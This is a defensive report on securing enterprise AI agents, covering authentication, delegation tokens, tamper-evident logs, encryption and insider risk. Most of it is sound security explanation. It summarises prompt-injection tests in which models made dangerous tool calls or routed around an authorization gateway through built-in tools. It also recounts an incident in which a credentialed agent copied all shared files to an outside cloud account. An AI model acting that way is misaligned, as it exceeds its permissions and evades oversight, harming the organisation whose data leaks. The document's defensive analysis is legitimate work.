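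The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that filers most commonly asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a separate one. It lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that hold this view. CNAS, a US think tank, similarly writes that access control and monitoring are long-standing concerns, but that agents add new problems.

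The individual responses differ over what deserves most attention. The OpenID Foundation puts credential sharing first, which makes the careless employee the main concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asks NIST to consider investing in research on resisting prompt injection, in which the adversary is often an outsider who can only write text. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, treats reliability failures as security threats, so an agent that merely makes mistakes belongs in the threat model. These priorities are compatible, but a company with a small security budget would spend it differently depending on which response it followed.

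People also disagree about how firm any rules should be. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warns that overly prescriptive or blanket regulation could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. People can therefore agree that agents need new safeguards and still disagree about whether governments should require particular ones.

### Unlikely, too costly or forgotten

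Every threat model leaves some adversaries out. The reason for each omission matters because it determines what the company should do next.

If Larkfield has twelve support employees who have worked together for years, it could reasonably predict that none of them will misuse the agent. That prediction may stop being reasonable if Larkfield hires fifty contractors. The threat model should record the evidence for the prediction and the changes that would make someone reconsider it.

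A company may also exclude an adversary from its threat model because stopping it would cost too much, even if the threat is real. Larkfield may accept that its cloud provider's administrators could read its agents' memory, because it cannot afford to move to specialised hardware. The risk remains, so Larkfield needs another way to limit the damage, such as keeping patients' details away from the agents. Writing the exclusion down also helps other people. A company that worries about physical tampering can tell from Bodea and colleagues' stated limits that Omega will not protect it from that threat.

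A company that forgets an adversary makes no decision about it, and so plans no review or way to limit the loss. This can easily happen when a company borrows a threat model. NIST set aside authentication flaws because its request was about the risks that are new with agents. That was sensible for a consultation, but a company that copied NIST's list as its complete threat model would have no entry for someone who logs in with a stolen password.

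In the restricted model, premise 1 assumes that an intruder is unlikely, and premise 2 assumes the same of a malicious employee. Premise 3 assumes that the agent does what the named person wants, and premise 5 depends on administrators leaving the records alone. Larkfield can test these assumptions, but the model also omits some possible adversaries. Premise 4 covers only people who write text inside the network, although customers' tickets arrive from outside it, and no premise mentions suppliers.

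## Can a traceable identity replace strong authentication?

The log entry about the clinic's export shows "ticket-agent" because the sender wrote that name, so the sender could have been an intruder on a sales laptop. Larkfield's engineer might answer that the company rarely needs to rule this out, because staff use the log to find out what went wrong and the names in it are correct on most days. Whether the log is good enough depends on how names get into it and what people use them for.

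### From a self-written name to a workload certificate

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity and credentials. Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They write that an identifier is insufficient unless the recipient can verify cryptographically that the sender controls it. Six common kinds of identity differ in how hard they are to forge:

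| Identity | Who can forge it | What a log entry proves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written name | Anyone who can send a message | Somebody sent a message with this name in it |
| Network address | Anyone who uses that machine or can take over its address | The message came from a machine that was using this address |
| Shared key | Every person or program that holds the key | The sender had the key |
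| Bearer token | Anyone who gets a copy before it expires | The sender had a token issued to the named agent |
| Token bound to a key | Whoever controls the agent's private key or the issuing service | The holder of that key made this particular request |
| Workload certificate checked by both sides | Whoever controls the agent's private key or the issuing service | The holder of that key opened the connection that carried the request |

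A network address identifies a machine at best. If the ticket agent and a test script run on the same server, their messages can come from the same address. A proxy between two programs replaces the sender's address with its own. Companies also reassign addresses, so anyone reading the log months later needs to know which machine had the address when the entry was written.

A shared key is one secret that several programs send with their requests. It improves on a self-written name by keeping out senders who don't have it, but any holder can still pose as any other. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because the keys convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. *AI Identity* reports that 45.6% of organisations still run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

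An issuer can give a bearer token to one agent and set it to expire, so the token can carry a verified name. But a copy works as well as the original, and anyone who can read the traffic on an unencrypted network can make one.

Binding the token to a key removes most of this weakness. The agent holds a private key, and the issuer puts the matching public key into the token. For each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a short proof containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The recipient checks the signature with the public key. A thief who has only the token cannot produce a new proof, but one who copies both the token and a proof could resend them, so the recipient must reject expired proofs and remember the numbers it has seen recently.

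Workload certificates usually come from an automatic service. In SPIFFE, a widely deployed standard for workload identity, the service checks facts about a running program, such as where it runs, against the company's policy and issues a short-lived credential if they match. If Larkfield's ticket agent then connects to the deployment agent through mutual TLS, each can verify the other's identity. Using SPIFFE doesn't guarantee this level of proof, though, because one of its three credential formats is a bearer token.

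A certificate is not always better than a token bound to a key. Mutual TLS protects everything on a connection, but the proof sent with a token covers a specific request and still works if the request passes through a proxy. Larkfield could reasonably use both.

Neither a traceable identity nor strong authentication can prove that an agent is behaving properly. *AI Identity* says that workload identity authenticates the container but not the content. *VET Your Agent* adds that certificates and hardware checks authenticate only what the host claims about its code and settings, so they still depend on an honest host. The paper proposes attaching a proof to each output instead. For agents that call a model over the internet, its preferred method typically took less than three times as long as a direct call.

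### Git and the Identification Protocol

Programmers have relied on unverified names for decades. Git, the most widely used version-control system, marks each change with an author name and email address that the programmer typed into a settings file. Git does not check either, so a programmer can enter a colleague's name and the history will show it. Teams accept this because they mostly use the name to find someone who can explain a line of code. The server that holds the shared repository uses a password, token or key, not the author name, to decide who may upload changes. Programmers who want proof of authorship can sign their changes.

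*Identification Protocol* (St. Johns, 1993) describes an older precedent. A server that receives a connection can query the connecting machine to find out which of its users opened it, and that machine returns a user name. The protocol was originally called the Authentication Server Protocol, and its maintainers renamed it to describe its function better. St. Johns warns that the reply is no more trustworthy than the machine that returns it or the organisation that runs that machine. For example, a user of a PC in an open lab could make it return any name. He strongly discourages using the replies for anything except auditing, and warns that using them to decide who gets access, even alongside other checks, may weaken security.

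oidentd's *Identification vs. Authentication*, the documentation for a program that answers these queries, repeats the warning. It also explains why the protocol was useful anyway. Operators of chat networks could use the replies to remove one abusive user without blocking everyone else on the same machine. This works if the machine's administrator is honest, even if some of its users are not.

At Larkfield, by contrast, the deployment agent acts on a message partly because the message appears to come from the ticket agent, so the name in the header influences access to production systems. St. Johns advised against this use, and Git servers require a real credential for it.

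### When 99% of the log is true

A log entry links an action to a name, but how reliably that name identifies the real sender depends on how well the system authenticated the request when it arrived. Storing the log carefully cannot make up for weak authentication.

Suppose Larkfield's message service carries 1,000 requests in a month, 20 of them harmful, and the senders of 10 of the harmful ones gave somebody else's name. If all the other names are correct, 99% of the log entries name the right party. But investigators look up the 20 harmful requests, and half of those entries name the wrong party. People forge names mainly when they have something to hide, so the errors are concentrated in the entries the company most needs.

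If Larkfield ran a routine check on 50 of the 1,000 entries, picked at random, and confirmed who had sent each one, it would find no forgery about 60% of the time. Forgeries also make the correct entries less useful as evidence. An employee whose name correctly appears beside a harmful request can say that somebody else wrote it, and her manager cannot prove otherwise from the log alone.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the 10 forgeries. The engineer's best reply is that a month at Larkfield would have none. Her colleagues are honest but make mistakes, and someone who has misconfigured an agent has no reason to put another person's name on its requests. If all 20 harmful requests are accidents under true names, staff can find the right person every time and fix the problem, and certificates would add work without telling them anything new. This is a good reply for debugging,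 and the long use of Git suggests that it holds up in practice.

However, honest people can also produce false names by accident. A developer might copy the ticket agent's code to test a change and forget to edit the header, so that two programs send messages as "ticket-agent". Such errors may be especially common among the harmful entries, since untested code causes more trouble than code that has run for months. The reply also doesn't cover outsiders, such as an intruder on the sales laptop, who has good reason to use a false name. Nobody can tell from the log whether a month contained ten forgeries or none.

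The engineer could check a doubtful entry against other records, such as who was signed in to which laptop at the time. This may well identify the sender. But the sign-in record is useful because the single sign-on system authenticated the employee, so the investigation still depends on authentication. Sign-in records also help less with automated programs, which may have no employee signed in.

A traceable name is enough for tracking down honest mistakes, but it can't replace strong authentication when Larkfield needs to establish who was responsible or when the name determines what a program may do.

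### How a signed request works

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, aiAuthZ, that authenticates each message a person sends to an agent and then decides which tools the agent may use for that person. The gateway runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for it.

Each user has a secret key, and the gateway holds a copy. When Larkfield's support employee asks the ticket agent to fix an export, her software would combine five items: her user ID, the session ID, a hash of her message, a nonce (a random value for one use only) and the current time. It would then compute a tag:

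tag = HMAC-SHA256(key, [user, session, hash of message, nonce, time])

HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash. The same key and input always produce the same tag, but someone without the key has no practical way to compute it. The sender's software sends the tag with the message.

The gateway then makes three checks:

1. The time must fall within an allowed window, which is 300 seconds by default.
2. The tag must match the one that the gateway computes with its own copy of the key.
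3. The nonce must be new, so that nobody can capture a message and send it again.

Because the tag also covers the message and the session, an attacker can't change the employee's words or move them into another session.

If the message passes, the gateway records the employee as the session's current user. Before the harness runs a tool, it must send the gateway the identifier of that verified message. The gateway uses the identifier to look up the employee and ignores any user identity the harness supplies. It then checks whether her role permits the tool, whether the details of the call are acceptable, and whether she has exceeded a rate limit. If a customer writes "the owner has approved this" in a ticket, the model may act on it, but the gateway still applies the employee's permissions.

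Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. He ran each attack five times per model and counted the attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous tool call at least once. The 14 models that completed all eight tests each refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call and took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

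The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, as Kodathala acknowledges. The test treated every caller as someone other than the agent's owner, and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, so any attempt to use them was bound to fail. The test does show that the outcome no longer depends on which model a company uses.

A more informative experiment removed parts of the design and tested it on nine attacks from the same study. The complete gateway stopped all nine. A version that checked the details of each call, but not who had sent the message, stopped four. The five it missed involved somebody posing as the owner. A policy that can't distinguish the owner from anyone else has to permit a tool for everybody or for nobody. Kodathala wrote the reduced versions himself, so the results are better evidence of each part's value than of how the gateway compares with competing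 products.

He also used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, though neither of the two models completed an attack even without it. It blocked the calls because its policy allowed payments only to known payees. Checking the user's identity did not help, because the injected text acted through the legitimate user's own session. The payee rule also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 100% to 80%.

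The gateway controls only the tools that a company routes through it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two harnesses enabled, the models used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Several permitted calls can also combine to cause harm.

The main limit for tracing is that the gateway and the employee hold the same key, so whoever operates the gateway could produce a valid tag for a message she never sent. The log can satisfy Larkfield's own administrators, but it would not convince an outsider who distrusts them, so it falls short of non-repudiation. At a disciplinary hearing, the employee could say that an administrator had fabricated the entry. That would be much harder to believe if she signed her messages with a private key that only she held. Kodathala suggests this as an option, though it requires more key management and slows messages down.

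### Keeping the first requester's name

A restart request at Larkfield passes from the employee to the ticket agent, then to the deployment agent, and finally to a production system. Mutual TLS covers one connection at a time, so the production system would be able to verify that the deployment agent had contacted it, but not that the employee had requested the restart.

Each program that relays the request opens a new connection with its own certificate. Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies, load balancers and gateways can break the link in the same way, even when they only forward traffic.

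The ticket agent could add the employee's name to its message. The name would again be self-written, but this time the deployment agent could at least identify which program wrote it. The ticket agent could also forward the employee's access token, but then every program that received the token could use it. Kasselman and colleagues call it an antipattern for a tool to forward an agent's token to the services behind it.

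Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out a better method. It relies on an authorization server, the system that issues access tokens. The ticket agent sends this server the token it received on the employee's behalf, together with proof of its own identity, and requests a new token for contacting the deployment agent. The new token names the employee as the person whose authority applies and the ticket agent as the program acting for her. The deployment agent makes a similar exchange before it contacts the production system, and the final token could contain this:

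```
{
  "sub": "support-employee",
  "aud": "production-system",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deployment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "ticket-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the employee, and "aud" identifies the system that should accept the token. The outer "act" identifies the program making the current request, and the inner "act" identifies the program that acted before it. Together they give the production system a delegation chain.

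The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token contains only the employee's identity, so the agent appears to be her. The request can pass every cryptographic check and still leave a misleading log, because the entry doesn't show that an agent was involved.

An exchange can also reduce what the next program may do. *AI Identity* argues that each step of a delegation should narrow the permitted actions. For calls between the parts of a single service, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, each of which works only for one transaction with fixed details. A program given such a token to restart one clinic's export could not use it to restart another's.

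The names of the earlier programs are the least reliable part of the chain. The authorization server signs the final token, so any change to it can be detected, but the ticket agent has not signed its own entry in the chain. The production system therefore has to trust that the server combined the right tokens. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so systems should not base access decisions on them.

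*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating an actor chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six formats that balance disclosure, privacy and proof differently. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), reports that existing specifications do not represent delegation relationships consistently across token types, or classify what kind of entity each actor is.

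The related standards are unfinished too. In July 2026, the IETF group on workload identity still listed its documents on mutual TLS and proof tokens as drafts. The group has since adopted the proposal from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a successor. Larkfield could use token exchange today with one authorization server that it runs itself, but products from different vendors may interpret a long chain differently.

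Even a valid chain can lead to the wrong person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin" identification for tying every action by an AI to a human principal. They warn that this requires telling AI systems apart, because otherwise one system's action may be attributed to another's principal. At Larkfield, if a dozen copies of the ticket agent ran at once under one name and one copy picked up another's token, every signature would be valid, but the chain would name the wrong employee.

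The chain also leaves out the customer whose ticket started the work, even if the customer's words led to the restart, because customers have not delegated any authority to the agent.

### What makes a record evidence

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates the claims that a log can support and lists the assumptions behind each one. A matching hash supports the claim that a stored record has not changed since somebody computed the hash. A signature supports the claim that the holder of a particular key signed the record. A timestamp from an outside service supports the claim that the record existed by a certain time. None of them establishes that the record is true. Brömme's model is conceptual, and he has not tested it on a working system, but it is useful for checking which claims a log can support.

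A log's value as evidence depends heavily on who or what writes it. An agent under investigation may be the one reporting what it did, and Brömme treats such a report as useful but insufficient. A company gets better evidence by recording events at a point that the agent must pass through and cannot control, such as the gateway that carries out its tool calls. Brömme adds that the evidence is weaker if the agents, the logger, the signing keys and the auditors all belong to one trust domain. Smaller organisations can get some separation between these by using separate keys or an outside audit service. By this standard, Larkfield's message log is better than an agent's own account because the message service writes it, not the agents.

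A log also needs to be tamper-evident, so that people can detect later changes. aiAuthZ links its entries by hashes, as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* does, and has a similar weakness. An administrator who can rewrite the whole log could compute a new, consistent chain. Kodathala's remedy is to regularly copy the latest hash to external storage that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten log would then not match the copy, but entries added since the last copy could still be changed without detection.

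The contents of each entry determine what an investigator can reconstruct. Kasselman and colleagues would require at least the following:

- the agent's authenticated identity, and the user or system it acts for
- the resource or tool, the requested action and the decision
- the time, and an identifier that connects related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason for it

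Larkfield's log would fall short, because its sender names are unauthenticated and it records no authorization decisions.

Completeness is the hardest property to establish, because a missing event leaves no hash or signature to check. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have produced a record and M is the number of those that did. Suppose the production systems counted 200 restarts by the deployment agent last month, but the agent's log contains only 190. Coverage is 190/200, or 95%, and Larkfield knows that ten records are missing. If an auditor had taken N from the agent's own log, coverage would have been 190/190, or 100%, and the auditor would have missed the ten absent records.

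This is why an agent's own report cannot show that it is complete. N has to come from an independent source, such as a workflow rule or the gateway's own records. Even full coverage shows only that every expected event has a record. If an agent sends data through an unlisted channel, neither number includes the transfer. The proofs in *VET Your Agent* have a similar limit, since they can authenticate the outputs a host delivers but cannot ensure that it delivers all of them.

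### Whether the action was intended and allowed

Suppose Larkfield adopts workload certificates, signed messages, token exchange and a separate log, and then the destination of a clinic's export changes again. Unless someone has stolen credentials or compromised a system, the records now show that a support employee asked the ticket agent to fix the export, that the ticket agent acted for her, and that the deployment agent changed the address.

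If the company's policy lets the deployment agent edit any setting, the change was authorized, however strange the new address looks. Authentication reliably identifies the agent the rules apply to, but it can't make up for rules that are too broad.

The signed message offers some evidence of what the employee intended. If Larkfield kept the text, staff can use the tag to confirm that she asked for a working export and never mentioned a new address. This would help to clear her, although staff would still need the full prompt to trace the address. An explicit approval also leaves some doubt because, as Brömme notes, the record of it cannot show that the person understood all the consequences.

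*AI Identity* describes verifying intent as one of five gaps that more engineering alone will not close. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to translate its task, usually written in ordinary language, into a set of required permissions before it requests access, but they leave the method out of scope. Larkfield's engineers would have to decide for themselves whether "fix the export" includes permission to send the data somewhere new.

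## Can a traceable identity replace encryption inside the network?

If Larkfield signed its agents' messages, it could prove which program sent each one, but anyone who could see the traffic could still read it. The log would not show who had read it, because it records requests, and someone can read passing traffic without making any. The engineer might consider this acceptable because only colleagues could look, but could not rely on the log to record what they do.

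### What transport encryption provides

Transport encryption protects data while it travels between two programs. The usual protocol is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects most websites. NIST's *Risk and Compliance Management*, a chapter of its guide to TLS inside companies, names eavesdropping, tampering and forgery as the general threats to data on a network. TLS provides a defence against each:

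- Someone who captures the traffic cannot read its content.
- If anyone alters a message on the way, the receiving program detects the change and rejects it.
- The calling program checks a certificate to confirm which server it has reached. In mutual TLS, the server checks the caller's certificate too.

The current version, TLS 1.3, also provides forward secrecy. An intruder who records Larkfield's traffic today and steals a server's private key next year still can't decrypt the recording.

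These protections have exceptions. TLS 1.3 has an optional feature that lets a returning program send data before the connection is fully set up, and an attacker can capture that data and send it again, even without being able to read it. NIST gives the example of a purchase that goes through twice, and at Larkfield the repeated request could be a restart.

A traceable identity provides none of these protections.

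### Why a reader leaves no trace

The message service logs only the requests it receives, so it has no record of someone who copies messages as they cross the network. The risk of being identified can't deter a person who knows this. Staff can't use the log to repair the harm either, because it doesn't show them that anything has happened. Even if they find out another way, they can replace a stolen password but can't undo the disclosure of customer data. Copying messages therefore violates both parts of premise 5 of the restricted model, that harm shows in the records and that staff can undo it in time.

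The engineer could fairly object that getting into a position to read traffic often leaves traces. Office switches normally deliver a message only to the machine it is meant for, so malware on a sales laptop could not read all the traffic. The intruder would have to trick other machines into sending their traffic through the laptop, or take over a server that already relays it, and a watchful team might notice. But Larkfield's engineers are already able to read agents' messages off the network, and do so when they debug. No log shows whether an engineer is fixing a fault or copying customer data.

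Suppose an intruder has taken over a server that relays internal traffic, and Larkfield has also left the connections to its ticket system, wiki and production systems unencrypted, as the restricted model permits. While the support employee waits for her export to be fixed, the intruder can collect:

- her request, and the messages between the two agents
- the ticket, wiki pages and source file that the harness fetches
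- the bearer tokens that the harnesses send with their requests

The connection to the outside model provider is probably encrypted, but that makes little difference because most of the prompt's contents have already crossed the internal network in readable form. An agent also gathers material from several systems for each task, so an eavesdropper using one well-placed machine may be able to read documents they would otherwise have to find one by one.

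The intruder can then use the tokens to create false entries in the trace. For example, the intruder can use the deployment agent's token to ask the production system to change a clinic's export. The production system checks the token, accepts it and logs the request under the deployment agent's name. Investigators have better reason to believe this entry than one based on a name the sender typed into a header, so they may spend days looking for a fault in the agent. If the token also names the support employee as the person whose authority applies, the log implicates her as well.

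Tokens bound to a private key would prevent this forgery, but they would not keep the prompts and documents secret. A company that uses them therefore still needs encryption, and one that relies on bearer tokens also needs it to keep its log accurate.

### Google's private links

Google once sent data unencrypted over links that it considered private. DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013) reports that in October 2013 the Washington Post published leaked documents suggesting that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly broken into the links that Google and Yahoo each used between their own data centres. Statewatch's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* quotes the newspaper's description of the project, called MUSCULAR, in which the NSA and its British counterpart copied entire data flows from fibre-optic cables. The data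 moved between servers unencrypted, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) explained, so the NSA had nothing to decrypt.

TimesLIVE's *NSA snooping outrages Google* (2013) reported that Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, objected to the interception of data from "our private fibre networks". The cables were private in the sense that only certain people were supposed to use them, but others could still copy the data passing through them.

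Google had begun to doubt the assumption before the story broke. About seven weeks earlier, *Google Boosting Encryption Between Data Centers* (Miller, 2013) reported that the company had sped up an existing programme to encrypt these links. Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* reported that a Google engineer announced in November that all the traffic shown in the leaked slides was now encrypted. By March 2014, Google was encrypting every Gmail message as it moved internally. *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* (Lidzborski, 2014) called this a top priority after the previous summer's revelations.

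Larkfield is unlikely to interest an intelligence agency that can tap long-distance cables, so the case is of little use for estimating its chances of being overheard. But it does show that a company with far more security staff could be wrong about who was reading its internal traffic. The public learned of the interception from a leak, so a lack of reported cases at smaller companies is weak evidence that nobody reads their traffic.

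### What encryption costs

Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, measured how much mutual TLS slows down communication between programs. They sent simulated requests to a simple web server that waited 200 milliseconds before each reply, first without encryption and then with mutual TLS built into the two programs. They repeated the test with four service meshes, which are layers of software that manage connections between a company's programs, including encryption, so that developers don't have to change the programs.

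The table shows the increase in 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finished. The service mesh results are for 3,200 requests a second.

| Set-up | Increase in latency |
|---|---|
| Mutual TLS without a service mesh | Up to 3% |
| Istio Ambient | 8% |
| Linkerd | 33% |
| Cilium | 99% |
| Istio | 166% |

Encryption caused little of the slowdown in Istio, the slowest service mesh tested. Istio cut the maximum number of requests per second by 95%, and by a similar amount with mutual TLS switched off. When Bremler Barr and colleagues also switched off Istio's parsing of web requests, throughput rose nearly fivefold. Most of the slowdown came from sending every request through an extra program that did several jobs besides encryption.

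Mutual TLS on its own did raise processor and memory use by up to 100%. But the added delay hardly matters for an agent. Without encryption, 99% of requests finished within 0.22 seconds, so a 3% increase adds about 7 milliseconds, while a model may take several seconds to reply. The tests used one cluster of machines and a very simple server, so Larkfield's figures would differ. The overhead can be greater on specialised hardware. Bodea and colleagues found substantial losses in network performance in virtual machines that protect their memory from the cloud operator, and attribute them to extra copying of data as well as mandatory encryption.

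A service mesh can also leave some traffic unencrypted. Cilium, by design, does not encrypt traffic between programs on the same machine. If Larkfield ran both agents on one server, their messages could still be readable with encryption switched on.

For a small company, managing certificates is probably a bigger burden than the delay. Larkfield could avoid much of this work at first. Ordinary TLS needs a certificate only for the server, so one certificate for the message service would encrypt the messages of two hundred agents. The service would still need another way to identify its callers, but someone reading the network traffic could no longer copy their tokens.

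Giving every program the same secret key would be a worse shortcut. TLS 1.3 allows connections that rely only on a key both sides already share. IETF's *NULL and psk_ke don't don't don't* (2023) points out that this mode lacks forward secrecy and doesn't keep the keys of individual connections secret when a whole group shares the original key. One compromised program could then expose every program's traffic.

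### Inspecting traffic without exposing it

Wanting to see what agents send is a better reason than cost for security teams to resist encryption. Many companies inspect internal traffic to detect intrusions, find faults and monitor fraud, according to NIST's *Now Available*. Under the older TLS 1.2, a company could often decrypt captured traffic by giving its monitoring tool a copy of the server's private key. Forward secrecy prevents this in TLS 1.3.

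In a NIST guide published in September 2025, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) set out to show that companies can adopt TLS 1.3 and still inspect their own traffic. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes the methods they tested in a laboratory:

- The company gives the server a key pair that it reuses for a limited period, and gives the monitoring tool a copy. The tool can then decrypt every connection to that server during the period.
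- A small program on the server copies the key of each new connection to the monitoring tool. This preserves forward secrecy, but the number of keys to store grows with the traffic.
- A device between the two programs ends the caller's encrypted connection, reads the content and sends it on over a second encrypted connection.

All of these restrict reading the traffic to a system that the company has chosen and can guard, but they also make that system a valuable target. NIST warns that a machine with the keys to a connection can read all the traffic on it and impersonate the programs at either end.

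The gateway that carries out an agent's tool calls is often a simpler place to inspect them, because it has to read each call anyway. Larkfield could encrypt the connections on both sides of the gateway and log the calls, the results and the authorization decisions there. In Bodea and colleagues' Omega system, an orchestrator similarly intercepts what each agent tries to do, checks it against a policy and records the action in a tamper-evident log. Such checks can be fast. Those in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* added about 174 microseconds per request in simulation.

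A gateway log would also meet most of the engineer's need for easy debugging. She could search it by task or by employee, which is hard to do with captured network traffic. The log would contain much of what the encryption was meant to protect, so Larkfield should remove tokens from it, encrypt it in storage and limit who can open it. Here a traceable identity can help deter snooping, because anyone who wants to read the log has to request it, and the system can record that request.

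NIST gives good reasons not to rely on this kind of logging alone. Sophisticated attackers often start by disabling or evading a machine's security tools, and a compromised machine may send false reports. Some older systems can't run such tools at all. Putting proxies between every layer of an application adds cost, delay and new points of failure. One gateway for agents' tool calls is a much smaller project, but it records only what passes through it. Larkfield would still want to watch the network for agents connecting to unexpected places, which it can often do without decrypting traffic.

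### What encryption leaves exposed

If a customer hides an instruction in a ticket, TLS delivers it to the ticket agent as faithfully as any other text.

TLS protects data only between the two ends of a connection. An attacker who controls the ticket agent's server can read everything after the harness decrypts it, and can send requests over the agent's encrypted connections. Those requests would arrive with a valid certificate.

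Encrypted traffic can still reveal something to an observer, because TLS hides a message's contents but not its approximate size or timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this was enough to reveal the topic of a conversation with a model. They recorded encrypted answers from 28 commercial models to 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from size and timing alone.

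McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on a measure that reaches 100% only if a classifier ranks every conversation on the target topic above all conversations on other topics. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71.2% for the most resistant one. They also estimated that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, then for 17 models an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. They advise caution about this estimate because they extrapolated it from data in which the topic was far more common.

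The results also predate defences that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed between August and October 2025. Other providers declined or did not respond. The study tested adding random padding, sending words in batches and inserting dummy packets. On a model that was hard to protect, each defence lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

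An eavesdropper between Larkfield and its model provider might use this method to learn that the ticket agent is working on a security flaw. But the experiment used single questions and a topic chosen in advance, whereas an agent calls the model many times for one task and often gets back a short tool call instead of a long answer. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to reveal more, but they did not test any.

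## Insider misuse and the limits of deterrence

Encryption and signed messages do not stop a support employee who is authorized to use the ticket agent from misusing it. Premise 2 of the restricted threat model addresses this risk by assuming that the company can identify its employees and deter them from misuse. Such an employee should be the easiest adversary to deter, but the threat of discipline works only under certain conditions, and agents can undermine all of them.

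### When the expected sanction exceeds the gain

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which a person compares the likely gain with the likely punishment. On the same reasoning, a company deters an employee from misuse when

G < d × a × S

- G is what she would gain.
- d is the chance that somebody notices the harm.
- a is the chance that the company then traces it to the right person.
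- S is what the sanction would cost her.

Suppose a Larkfield employee could sell the customer list for $100,000, and that losing her job and being sued would cost her $500,000. If the chance of noticing the harm (d) is 0.6 and the chance of then attributing it to her (a) is 0.9, the expected sanction is 0.6 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $270,000, which is more than she would gain from the sale. If d is 0.5 and a is 0.3, the expected sanction is only $75,000 and deterrence fails. The sanction is the same in both cases and d is only a little lower, so most of the drop comes from worse attribution.

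Harsher punishment is a poor substitute. With d at 0.5 and a at 0.3, the sanction would have to cost her more than about $667,000 to deter her, and an employer can't take more from her than she has.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that she weighs everything in money and doesn't mind risk. It depends on her own estimates of d and a, not the company's, so monitoring she doesn't know about can catch misuse but can't deter it.

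### How agents change each term

An agent can increase what an employee gains from misuse by fetching data that she could not open herself. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Current frameworks do not settle whose permissions apply. If the agent has all twelve people's permissions, a support employee can use it to get a document that only an engineer may read. If it has only the permissions that all twelve share, she can't, but the engineer may find the agent too limited to be useful.

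An agent that stays within an employee's permissions may still find more than the employee would. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers, counts ordinary employees as insider threats when their access rights have grown far beyond what their jobs require. In an afternoon, an agent can search everything such an employee has access to, including material she may not know she can open.

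Agents can also lower the chance that somebody notices misuse. Suppose Larkfield's staff read 20 log entries a day. If employees' own actions produce 200 entries, each entry has a 10% chance of review. If agents bring the total to 10,000, the chance falls to 0.2%. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't solve this. The OpenID Foundation warns that people who face hundreds of requests in a session start to approve them by reflex. Automated monitoring can cover far more entries, but much of it relies on each credential being used by one person with steady habits. When an employee shares her credential with an agent, odd hours and huge volumes look normal.

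Insider misuse is harder to attribute when an employee can blame an agent. At a 2026 security conference, Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast described an employee who built an agent to gather research data and gave it his own credentials. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, the agent copied all of the organisation's shared files on OneDrive to an outside cloud account. The employee later left, but nobody disabled his account, and the agent kept running until security tools detected its unusual number of automated requests.

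Juncker's company sells security products and nobody appears to have checked his story independently, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. He presents it as an agent that went too far by itself. But an employee who wanted to steal the documents could have left the same records and given the same explanation, which a manager would have trouble rejecting because agents do sometimes exceed their instructions. Forged names and missing delegation chains make attribution even harder.

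Sanctions deter some people less than others. An employee who has already accepted another job loses little if Larkfield dismisses her. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, notes that insiders who take proprietary data to a competitor are often the hardest to catch, unless the company has specific checks for departing staff. These insiders may be unlikely to be noticed and have little to lose if they are. Someone acting under a threat may fear the person making it more than she fears her employer. An outsider using a stolen account expects the company to punish the account's owner.

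A company may not know who its employees are. Carrier Management's examples include job candidates who use false identities and subcontractors who share credentials across several full-time roles. In both cases, single sign-on would accept the login and the log would show a genuine employee account, but the company would be wrong about who was using it.

### What the surveys count

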